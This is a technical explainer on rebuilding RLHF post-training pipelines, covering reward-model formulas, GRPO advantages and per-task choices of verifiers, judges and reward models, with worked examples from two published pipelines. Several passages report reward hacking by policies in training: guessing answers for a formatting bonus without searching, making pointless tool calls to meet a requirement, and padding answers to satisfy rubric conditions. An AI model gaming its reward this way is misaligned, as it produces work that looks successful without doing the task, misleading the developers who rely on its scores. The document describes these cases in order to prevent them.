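# Reproducing RLHF training pipelines: choosing and recording reward models, judges and hyperparameters for each task

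## What an RLHF pipeline contains and what it means to rebuild one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions like it. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through further training stages, which together form the RLHF pipeline (many developers call this "post-training"). In current models, much of the reward used in the pipeline comes from computer programs or other models. The RLHF stage, in the narrower sense, is the one stage that trains the language model to raise the score it gets from a model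 trained on preferences.

Developers publish the results of RLHF pipelines more fully than the choices behind them. In *Rufus-Air*, an Amazon report on one pipeline, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain that accounts of post-training often resemble system cards, the summaries that accompany finished models, and leave out the details another team would need to rebuild the pipeline. Most of those details are small decisions, such as which reward to use for each task or how many answers to sample per question.

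### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern for RLHF pipelines with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The team used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the fine-tuned model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more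 likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it samples during training is a rollout. The policy imitates text that others wrote during fine-tuning, then learns from scores on its own text during reinforcement learning. The gain was large in 2022, when labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

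### Three formulas

A reward model has to turn comparisons into scores. People disagree about which answer is better (the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so the usual method treats a preference as a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j*:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

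Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function, or sigmoid, of the gap between them, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Another team could train a reward model on the same comparisons and get the same preferences with a different zero. The different zero matters only if a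 later rule treats positive and negative scores differently, such as a length penalty that applies only to positive scores.

The second formula is the objective that the policy maximises, as Lambert, in *Training Overview*, presents it in slightly different notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

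The policy is $\pi$, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. An answer that has become twice as probable contributes a penalty of about 0.69β.

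A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far training can raise the reward. This constraint exists because a reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimization against the reward model, the policy learns to produce answers that score well without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking.

The third formula concerns the update itself. PPO relies on an extra network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

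$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ is how much better answer *i* scored than the rest of its group, in units of the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, which puts the correct answer 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer 0.25 below it. The squared deviations sum to 0.75. Dividing that sum by three (one less than the group size) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its deviation divided by 0.5, which is 1.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. The table gives the result for the other possible groups.

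| Correct answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

A lone success counts for much more than a success in an evenly split group. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. When all four answers earn the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

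The formula leaves open which definition of the standard deviation to use. Dividing the sum of squares by four instead of three is equally valid, and it gives 0.43 and raises the lone success from 1.5 to 1.73. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to PPO's loss, lists this convention among the choices that affect the estimate, but most papers write only "std". Chang and colleagues' algebra for their search stage implies dividing by one less than the group size. The two versions differ by 15% in a group of four and by 3% in a group of sixteen. This factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it mainly changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

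Where that penalty is applied also varies. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, explains that standard GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Dividing by the standard deviation would rescale a penalty inside the reward but not one in the loss, so the same β can restrain the model by different amounts.

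### Where the reward comes from

None of these formulas depends on what produces the reward. In current pipelines, a verifier, a judge or a reward model produces it, and an example prompt for each shows how they differ.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer by rule or by running it. Chang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" appearing once. A few lines of Python can check whether an answer complies. Verifiers also check the final answer to a math problem against a known solution, and run generated code against unit tests.

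A judge is a general language model with instructions to grade. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user mentions a shellfish allergy at the start of a conversation and the policy must respond several turns later. The judge receives a rubric, a written list of conditions, including that the response recommend no dish containing shellfish. A program that searched for the word "shellfish" would miss a recommendation of paella, which often contains it.

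Some prompts, such as Ouyang and colleagues' example "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", have no solution to match and no obvious list of conditions to check. A reward model is useful for these prompts because people can still usually say which of two answers they prefer. Its score for a single answer means little by itself, but the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people would choose.

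### From one pipeline to a chain of stages

InstructGPT used one reward model and one round of reinforcement learning. *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an interview with notes in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, traces how later pipelines departed from this design. Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) went through several rounds of RLHF with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Llama 3 (July 2024) went through six rounds but used its reward model only to select good samples. The policy then learned from pairs of better and worse answers by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during the update.

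The most important change for present pipelines came in November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3. Its training followed fine-tuning and DPO with a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. The institute named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Two months later, DeepSeek's R1 made such training the main part of the pipeline. According to Lambert, R1 was trained in four stages: fine-tuning on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a final round that used both verifiers and reward models.

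In 2026 pipelines grew longer and more varied. GLM-5 (February 2026) was trained in separate stages for reasoning, agentic work (long tasks with tools) and general behaviour, while other laboratories trained specialist models and merged them into one. Each new task tends to bring its own reward source, prompts and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training starts), which together form its per-task configuration. A team copying a current pipeline may have to get seven of these configurations right, compared with one for InstructGPT.

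### Rufus-Air and Nemotron-Cascade

Amazon published Rufus-Air in September 2026. Chang and colleagues start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Their pipeline has eight stages, each continuing from the previous stage's weights. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples, continues with reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding as an agent and web search, and ends with an RLHF stage. Programs supply the reward for reasoning, coding, general tool use and coding as an agent. Instruction following combines programs with a judge, search relies on a judge, and the RLHF stage uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that anyone can download. The team commissioned no new human labels. The finished model beats the official assistant version of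 GLM-4.5-Air on every benchmark they report except one for creative writing.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that NVIDIA released in December 2025. It starts from two smaller base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. The models go through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and then five reinforcement learning stages: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. RLHF is the first of these stages, whereas Rufus-Air puts it last. Wang and colleagues trained their own 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, and they use GRPO without a KL penalty throughout. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark than DeepSeek-R1-0528, the 671-billion-parameter model that generated the coding answers it was fine-tuned on. NVIDIA released the models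 and the training data.

### Re-running, rebuilding and extending

Both teams offer their pipelines for others to use, but "reproducing" one can mean several things, and researchers have never agreed on the terms. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of competing definitions, includes one in which reproducibility requires changes to the experiment and replicability avoids them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, uses "reproducible" in almost the opposite sense, to mean using the same data and the same analytical tools. It is clearer to say that a team re-runs, rebuilds or extends a pipeline. These verbs roughly match the three degrees of reproducibility in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), which range from exactly the same results with the same implementation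 to consistent findings whatever the implementation and data.

Re-running a pipeline means executing the original code on the original files, and it succeeds if the outputs are identical. This requires the same weights, data, random seeds and software versions, and even those may not be enough. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a study of mathematical training without reference answers, reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives different outputs for the same input when the batch size changes, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. Reinforcement learning compounds small differences. One changed token can flip a reward, which alters the update, and the altered policy writes different answers in the next round.

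External models are another obstacle to a re-run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used hosted language models to write reward functions for simple simulated tasks. The release includes the frozen functions, so others can repeat the training without calling the hosted models again. If a judge grades rollouts during training, a re-run must call it again, because the answers it grades do not exist until the run produces them.

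To rebuild a pipeline is to reconstruct it from the written and machine-readable record its makers left. A rebuild succeeds here if its behaviour is statistically similar to the original's. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts a definition of this kind, requiring an outcome that is the same or "adequately similar". *R^2E* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, applies a similar standard to its own results, saying that their range and the ranking of methods should recur even though the exact numbers will not.

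How close a rebuild's results must be to the original's depends on the noise in the evaluation. Chang and colleagues evaluated a single checkpoint (a saved set of weights) more than once on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, under the same conditions, and the scores differed by 4.6 points. A three-point shortfall on that test therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with a rebuild. Even a real shortfall could come from either the record or the new code, so *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) makes checking the implementation part of rebuilding. For some parts of Rufus-Air, outsiders can at best rebuild rather than rerun the original, because its search stage trained against an internal Amazon search service.

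Extending a pipeline means adapting it to a new task or a new base model. There is no original score to match, so the method has to carry over, including how its makers chose their settings. Sometimes this is easy, as when the Allen Institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own OLMo 2 base models within about a month. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert, who worked on both, recalls no special effort. He is less hopeful about larger pipelines. He says that advising a team on one would require spending twenty hours a week with the details of its recipe, and that even a fully documented recipe is "still hard to modify and study".

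## Choosing the kind of reward for each task

Each task's configuration starts with the reward source because other settings depend on it. Chang and colleagues, for instance, changed the advantage formula in their search stage because the judge there graded inconsistently. A team can use a verifier, a judge with a rubric, a reward model or some combination. The choice depends mainly on how much of an answer's quality a program can check.

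### A decision procedure

For each task, a team can work through four steps:

1. If a program can tell whether the result is right, use a verifier. This covers mathematics problems with one final answer, code with tests, and tool use that should leave a database in a known state.
2. If a program can check only some of the conditions that a good answer must meet, write all of them down as a rubric. Programs check the conditions they can, and a judge grades the rest.
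3. If people can say which of two answers is better but cannot list the conditions in advance, use a reward model.
4. Before training, imagine the worst answer that would still earn full reward. If the policy could easily produce it, add a second reward source or remove the prompts that invite it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, goes further on the first step and advises making the task verifiable if at all possible. Most of its example tasks were chosen partly because a program could check them, so it offers less evidence about open-ended work. For the second step, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several published hybrids, including VerIF, which combines code checks with a language model's verdict for instruction following.

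Rufus-Air fits this procedure closely. The table shows what earns reward in each of its stages.

| Stage | Reward source | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | The model imitates nine million examples |
| Reasoning | Programs: an answer matcher for mathematics, generated Python checkers for puzzles, approximate text matching for science | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0, with a penalty for length beyond the shortest correct rollout |
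| Coding | Program that runs up to 50 tests per problem | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Instruction following | Python functions for the conditions they can check, a judge for the others | Positive reward only if the answer meets every condition |
| General tool use | Program that inspects the simulated environment at the end | 1 if its final state meets the task's criteria, otherwise 0 |
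| Coding as an agent | The task's own tests, run in a sandbox | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| Web search | Judge that compares the final answer with a known one | 0 to 1, with partial credit; −0.1 for using up the budget without answering |
| RLHF | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | The model's score, reduced for overlong answers if it is positive |

Making a task checkable usually means discarding prompts. For their mathematics stage, Wang and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, which a policy can guess, and proofs, which a program can't easily verify. For general tool use, Chang and colleagues took tasks from AgentWorldModel, a public collection of simulated environments whose reward includes a judge to allow for faults in the simulations. They dropped the judge and instead removed every task that neither a strong model nor the starting policy ever passed.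 This and a difficulty filter cut 10,000 tasks to about 2,000.

Some tasks fall between the first two steps. Every question in the search stage has a known answer, but the policy can phrase it in many ways, and some answers are lists or descriptions, so Chang and colleagues used a judge. For science questions in the reasoning stage, they settled for a program that accepts near matches.

A verifier may also exist but be impractical to run at scale. Software repair tasks come with tests, and Rufus-Air runs them. Wang and colleagues chose not to, because earlier projects that ran each fix in its own container (an isolated software environment) had managed only about 10,000 training tasks. Their reward compares the policy's fix with the one a person wrote. An exact match earns 1, unchanged code earns 0, and a fix that can't be parsed earns −1. For anything else, they ask another language model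 whether the two fixes are equivalent and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward. The unified 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, so the substitute evidently works. It may still give too low a reward to a correct fix that looks nothing like the human one.

### Cost, noise and exposure to reward hacking

Verifiers that match mathematical answers are instant and nearly free, as *What Broke & Why* describes verifiers in general, but running code takes time. In one of Wang and colleagues' configurations, checking a batch of 1,024 programs took 1,172 seconds, which they cut to 416 by computing rewards asynchronously. Agents are more expensive still. Chang and colleagues keep a sandbox running throughout each coding trajectory, and their service, sized for about 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes, costs roughly $10,000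 a month to maintain.

A verifier gives the same answer the same score every time, although the score can be wrong. If the tests miss an edge case, a faulty program passes, so Wang and colleagues removed problems with thin test coverage. Infrastructure failures can also be mistaken for policy failures, so Chang and colleagues mark rollouts whose sandbox failed to start or whose connection dropped, and exclude them from the group before computing advantages.

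Flattery does not affect a program's verdict, so the risk of reward hacking is low. The remaining risk comes from whatever the program does not check, and sometimes from the reward values assigned to its verdicts. Wang and colleagues penalise reasoning that switches language partway through. In mathematics such a rollout gets −1, while a wrong answer gets 0. The same −1 hurt performance in the coding stage, and they suggest that GRPO's comparison within groups was the cause. Suppose all four programs in a group fail and one rollout also mixes languages. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so each of the three ordinary failures gets the same positive advantage as a correct answer does when three out of four are correct. Training then reinforces failed programs because they do not mix languages. Wang and colleagues replaced the −1 with 0 for coding.

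Judges cost more per answer than a simple check, and their prices vary widely. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different language models as judges (which they call verifiers) to grade answers against rubrics. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. At those rates, grading 96,000 rollouts would cost about $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma. Opus graded one condition per call and Gemma up to three, but most of the difference came from the price per token.

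Policies trained with the cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, also did well. Averaged over all settings, they scored one point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. However, Plesner and colleagues selected Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with Opus, so they have not shown that spending the $12,800 on Opus would bring no improvement. Very weak judges harmed training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with LFM2 24B as its judge ended up well below its starting score. Measuring a judge's agreement with stronger judges helped to identify such cases but did not reliably identify the best judge for training.

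Noise is a bigger problem with judges than with programs. Chang and colleagues found that their search judge sometimes gave the same answer different grades. An early version of their reward also gave a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box, and the policy learned to exploit this by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and now require at least two successful tool calls before any positive reward. A policy that has memorized the answer can still meet this requirement with two pointless searches, so they check the transcripts for this.

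Reward models take little compute to run. Chang and colleagues added one machine to the eight already training the policy. Preference data is the expensive part, and they avoided collecting it by downloading a trained reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* adds that reward models can be opaque, which makes it harder to work out why a bad answer scored well.

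Reward models give noisy scores, and a higher score does not always mean a better answer. They are also the kind of reward most exposed to reward hacking, particularly on prompts unlike those they were trained on. Wang and colleagues saw unfamiliar prompts destabilise or collapse training, so they draw RLHF prompts from the reward model's own training set. Chang and colleagues tried several public prompt sets, including HelpSteer3, whose prompts are varied and often complex. With those prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also found that the reward model could not reliably score responses to instruction-following or agentic prompts. They chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older set of mostly short conversations about helpfulness and harm.

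### When the reward does not fit the task

Nemotron-Cascade shows the damage from using a reward model to score what a program should check, and from using a program to score what it can't fully assess.

Wang and colleagues keep mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF stage. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts lowered scores on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by about 2%. A reward model can score a clear, confident solution with the wrong answer above a correct one, and nothing in the RLHF stage would correct that error. The 2% drop is smaller than the difference Chang and colleagues found between repeat evaluations of one checkpoint on the same test, so the stronger reason for removing these prompts is that the later mathematics stage has a better reward.

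The second mismatch was much larger. IFEval is a benchmark of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. On the unified 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer directly or reason first, the RLHF stage cut the IFEval score by 20.7 points, from 70.8 to 50.1. Almost all other scores improved, including ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, which rose from 70.0 to 90.1, and AIME 2025, which rose by 2.2 points.

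Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with a strict constraint. For example, a user who asks for exactly three sentences may get a fuller answer that most people would prefer if they had not seen the request. But the score on IFBench, a second benchmark with less familiar constraints, rose from 21.2 to 24.5 during the same stage.

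The next stage trains on checkable instructions. Wang and colleagues tried using the checker alone as the reward in early experiments, and the results on human preference got worse. The checker gives full reward to a badly written answer to "write a summary within 300 words" as long as the answer is short enough. The fourth step of the procedure should catch answers like this.

### Combining a checker with a reward model

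For models that always reason before answering, Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards so that any answer that follows the instruction should score higher than any answer that breaks it. Among answers that follow the instruction, better-written ones should score higher.

Adding the reward model's raw score to the checker's 1 or 0 would not achieve this. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a polished answer that ignores the instruction could still come out on top. They first normalise the scores within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, which removes the reward model's arbitrary zero and scale. The sigmoid then puts each normalised score between 0 and 1:

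$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}, \qquad r_i=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}} & \text{if answer } i \text{ meets the constraints}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward model's score for answer *i* and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. An answer that follows the instructions gets a reward between 1 and 2, and any other answer gets 0, however well written it is.

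Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the one scoring 8 breaks the constraint. The mean is 5. The squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24. The normalised scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.21, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.79. The first three answers therefore earn 1.21, 1.39 and 1.61, and the last earns 0. (Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give 1.24, 1.40 and 1.60.)

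GRPO then normalises these rewards again to get the advantages. The table compares them with the advantages that each reward would produce alone.

| Reward-model score | Meets the constraint | Combined reward | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, reward model alone | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.21 | 0.58 | −1.34 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.39 | 0.58 | −0.45 | 0.54 |
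| 6 | Yes | 1.61 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 8 | No | 0 | −1.73 | 1.34 | −1.69 |

The reward model alone most strongly reinforces the answer that breaks the constraint. The checker alone gives the same reward to every answer that meets the constraint, regardless of quality. The combined reward discourages the violation almost as strongly as the checker does, while still ranking the other answers by quality.

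Two details of the formula are easy to get wrong in a rebuild. First, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, including answers that break the constraint. If they covered only the answers that meet it, the first three rewards would be 1.23, 1.50 and 1.77. Second, when every answer meets the constraint, the advantages are almost the same as with the reward model alone, so the stage reverts to RLHF on easy instructions. If the answer scoring 8 had met the constraint, for example, the four advantages would be −1.32, −0.50, 0.50 and 1.32. Wang and colleagues filter out prompts that provide no useful gradient. Whether that filter uses the checker's verdict or the combined reward should be recorded, because the two would treat such a group differently.

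After this stage, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score had risen from 45.5 to 83.3, while its ArenaHard score had fallen by 3.6 points. The unified model did better with a simpler fix. Wang and colleagues limited its instruction-following training to the mode where it answers directly, because they expected it to write fewer poor answers there and so have less chance to exploit the checker. Its IFEval score rose from 50.1 to 90.4, while its ArenaHard score fell by 2.1 points.

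Later pipelines suggest that the interference is avoidable. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's account of the successor, puts instruction following first and uses the checker without a reward model. Training on instructions still lowered human preference scores, but the later RLHF stage restored them and barely affected instruction following. Wang and colleagues had tried putting instruction following first and got much worse results. They had also predicted that a stronger, generative reward model (one that writes out an assessment) might handle strict constraints better. The successor uses one, but its fine-tuning data and training tasks also changed, so the new reward model may not fully explain the improvement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also acknowledges that RLHF can trade off against instruction following to some extent.

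Rufus-Air ran RLHF last, with an ordinary reward model, and its IFBench score rose only from 80.0 to 80.7 during that stage. Its RLHF prompts left out instruction following. The stage was also short, with roughly 110,000 rollouts compared with about 820,000 for Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF, going by the settings each team reports. A reward model is less likely to undo earlier training if the policy spends less time optimising against it.

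### What to put in a rubric

Chang and colleagues' instruction-following stage uses two datasets. One has 14,000 single requests with two to six constraints each, all of which Python code can check. The other has 13,000 conversations, with an average of 2.7 rubric conditions for the final response. In both, an answer earns reward only if it meets every condition.

The rubrics include only conditions that the answer must satisfy. With these rubrics, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 over the training stage. Padding earns no reward under such a rubric, and an extra sentence can break a length limit or introduce a forbidden word. When the rubrics also listed desirable but optional qualities, bringing the total to about ten conditions per prompt, the policy began writing long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many conditions as possible.

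The longer rubrics in this comparison had more conditions and also included optional ones, so two things changed at once. The number of conditions alone can matter when an answer must meet all of them. If a judge marks each condition wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will make at least one error 14% of the time with three conditions and 40% of the time with ten.

Long rubrics can work with a different scoring rule. The medical questions that Plesner and colleagues used have about twelve conditions each, with positive weights for things a good answer includes and negative weights for mistakes. The reward is the total weight of the conditions that apply to the answer, divided by the total positive weight. If the conditions have weights of 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets the first and makes the error described in the third scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The same answer would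 score 0 under Chang and colleagues' rule. Another team therefore needs both the rubric and the scoring rule to reproduce the reward.

### Published guidelines and the evidence behind them

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys how developers build alignment data and recommends a configuration for each of several common situations. For mathematics, coding and logic, it recommends sampling several answers per prompt, checking them with compilers or known solutions, and normalising the rewards within each group. Both running examples do this.

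Song and Rufus-Air differ on whether to reward individual steps or only the outcome. Song argues that complex reasoning needs step-level rewards, because grading only the final result does not show where the reasoning went wrong. Rufus-Air uses only outcome rewards in its reasoning and coding stages and in its two agent stages with program-based rewards. Its coding stage still raised LiveCodeBench by 7.3 points without step-level rewards, though they might have raised it more.

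For creative writing, Song recommends using existing or deliberately varied responses, ranked by a strong judge, to preserve diversity. Chang and colleagues instead used their general RLHF stage, which raised their creative-writing score from 38.6 to 53.0, still below the official GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3. They have not tried a reward model tuned for style, so this one weak result isn't enough to tell which method is better.

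Song also warns against collapsing conflicting goals into a single score. The combined reward above is a single number, but good writing can't make up for a broken constraint. The reward is therefore consistent with the purpose of the warning, at least when one of the goals is a strict condition.

The guidelines come from a reading of earlier papers, and Song says they are not universally optimal. Support for the rules in this section is also mixed.

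| Rule | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Use a verifier where a program can check the result | Scores before and after the relevant stages of both pipelines | Experience |
| Keep mathematics prompts out of RLHF | Early runs by Wang and colleagues, with a drop of about 2% | Small ablation |
| Avoid using an instruction checker alone | Early runs by Wang and colleagues | Experience |
| Combine the checker with a reward model | Scores before and after the stage | Experience |
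| Drop prompts that the reward model cannot score | Chang and colleagues' runs on different prompt sets, described without scores | Ablation |
| Limit rubrics to necessary conditions | Chang and colleagues' runs with short and long rubrics, described without scores | Informal comparison |
| Consider a cheap judge | Plesner and colleagues' runs with up to twelve judges under one training method | Controlled comparison |

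The rule about the price of a judge is the best tested, but only on policies with at most 8 billion parameters. The first rule has the least direct testing, because before-and-after scores can't show how a judge or reward model would have done on the same prompts. Few developers would run that comparison when they already have a program that can supply the reward.

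## Choosing a reward model and recording it

Once a team has decided that a task needs a reward model, it can download one of the many public models or train its own. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute. The team can use public benchmarks to narrow the choice to a few candidates, then have each one score the starting policy's answers to the planned training prompts. Candidates that still look good go into a short pilot of the RLHF stage, during which the team monitors answer length and the abilities that the stage is not meant to change.

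### Shortlisting by benchmark

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy. RewardBench, the best known, gives the reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often it scores the better one higher, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them, and about 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

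Wang and colleagues used the original RewardBench to choose a backbone. A backbone is the language model that developers turn into a reward model by adding an output layer that returns a single number. The table shows the overall scores and the scores on Chat Hard, a section of difficult comparisons.

| Backbone | RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.2 | 87.7 |
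| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.2 | 89.7 |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode | 46.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking mode | 91.7 | 87.9 |

Larger backbones did better. WorldPM-72B, a Qwen2.5 model with extra training on 15 million preference pairs, led early in training, but the plain 72B model later slightly overtook it. Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length before it answers, did worse than guessing in thinking mode. It scored 45 points higher in non-thinking mode but still trailed the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training had concentrated on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

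That weakness may depend on the preference data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Chang and colleagues downloaded for Rufus-Air, also has a Qwen3 backbone. It ranked sixth in Malik and colleagues' table of leading reward models, with a score of 78.4. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a Llama 3.1 8B backbone ranked first, with 84.1.

Section scores can be more useful than the total. The Skywork model that Rufus-Air uses scored 96.4 at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones, but only 50.0 on precise instruction following, where three of the four answers break a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". The benchmark thus reveals the same problem with instruction-following prompts as Chang and colleagues' training runs, using much less compute.

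### Why a high score is not enough

A benchmark predicts a reward model's performance better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers (16 here) and the reward model picks one. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

They then used 17 reward models to train the policy Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave poor results. Above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, however, most of the well-matched reward models brought the policy to roughly the same level, near the 60.3 of the Allen Institute's own DPO model, so a reward model scoring 68 was hardly more useful than one scoring 50.

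Wang and colleagues also found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest scorer did not always produce the best one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF among the top models. A benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting weak candidates but a poor way to rank the rest. Consulting several benchmarks adds little, because their scores are mostly closely correlated. Among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other tests.

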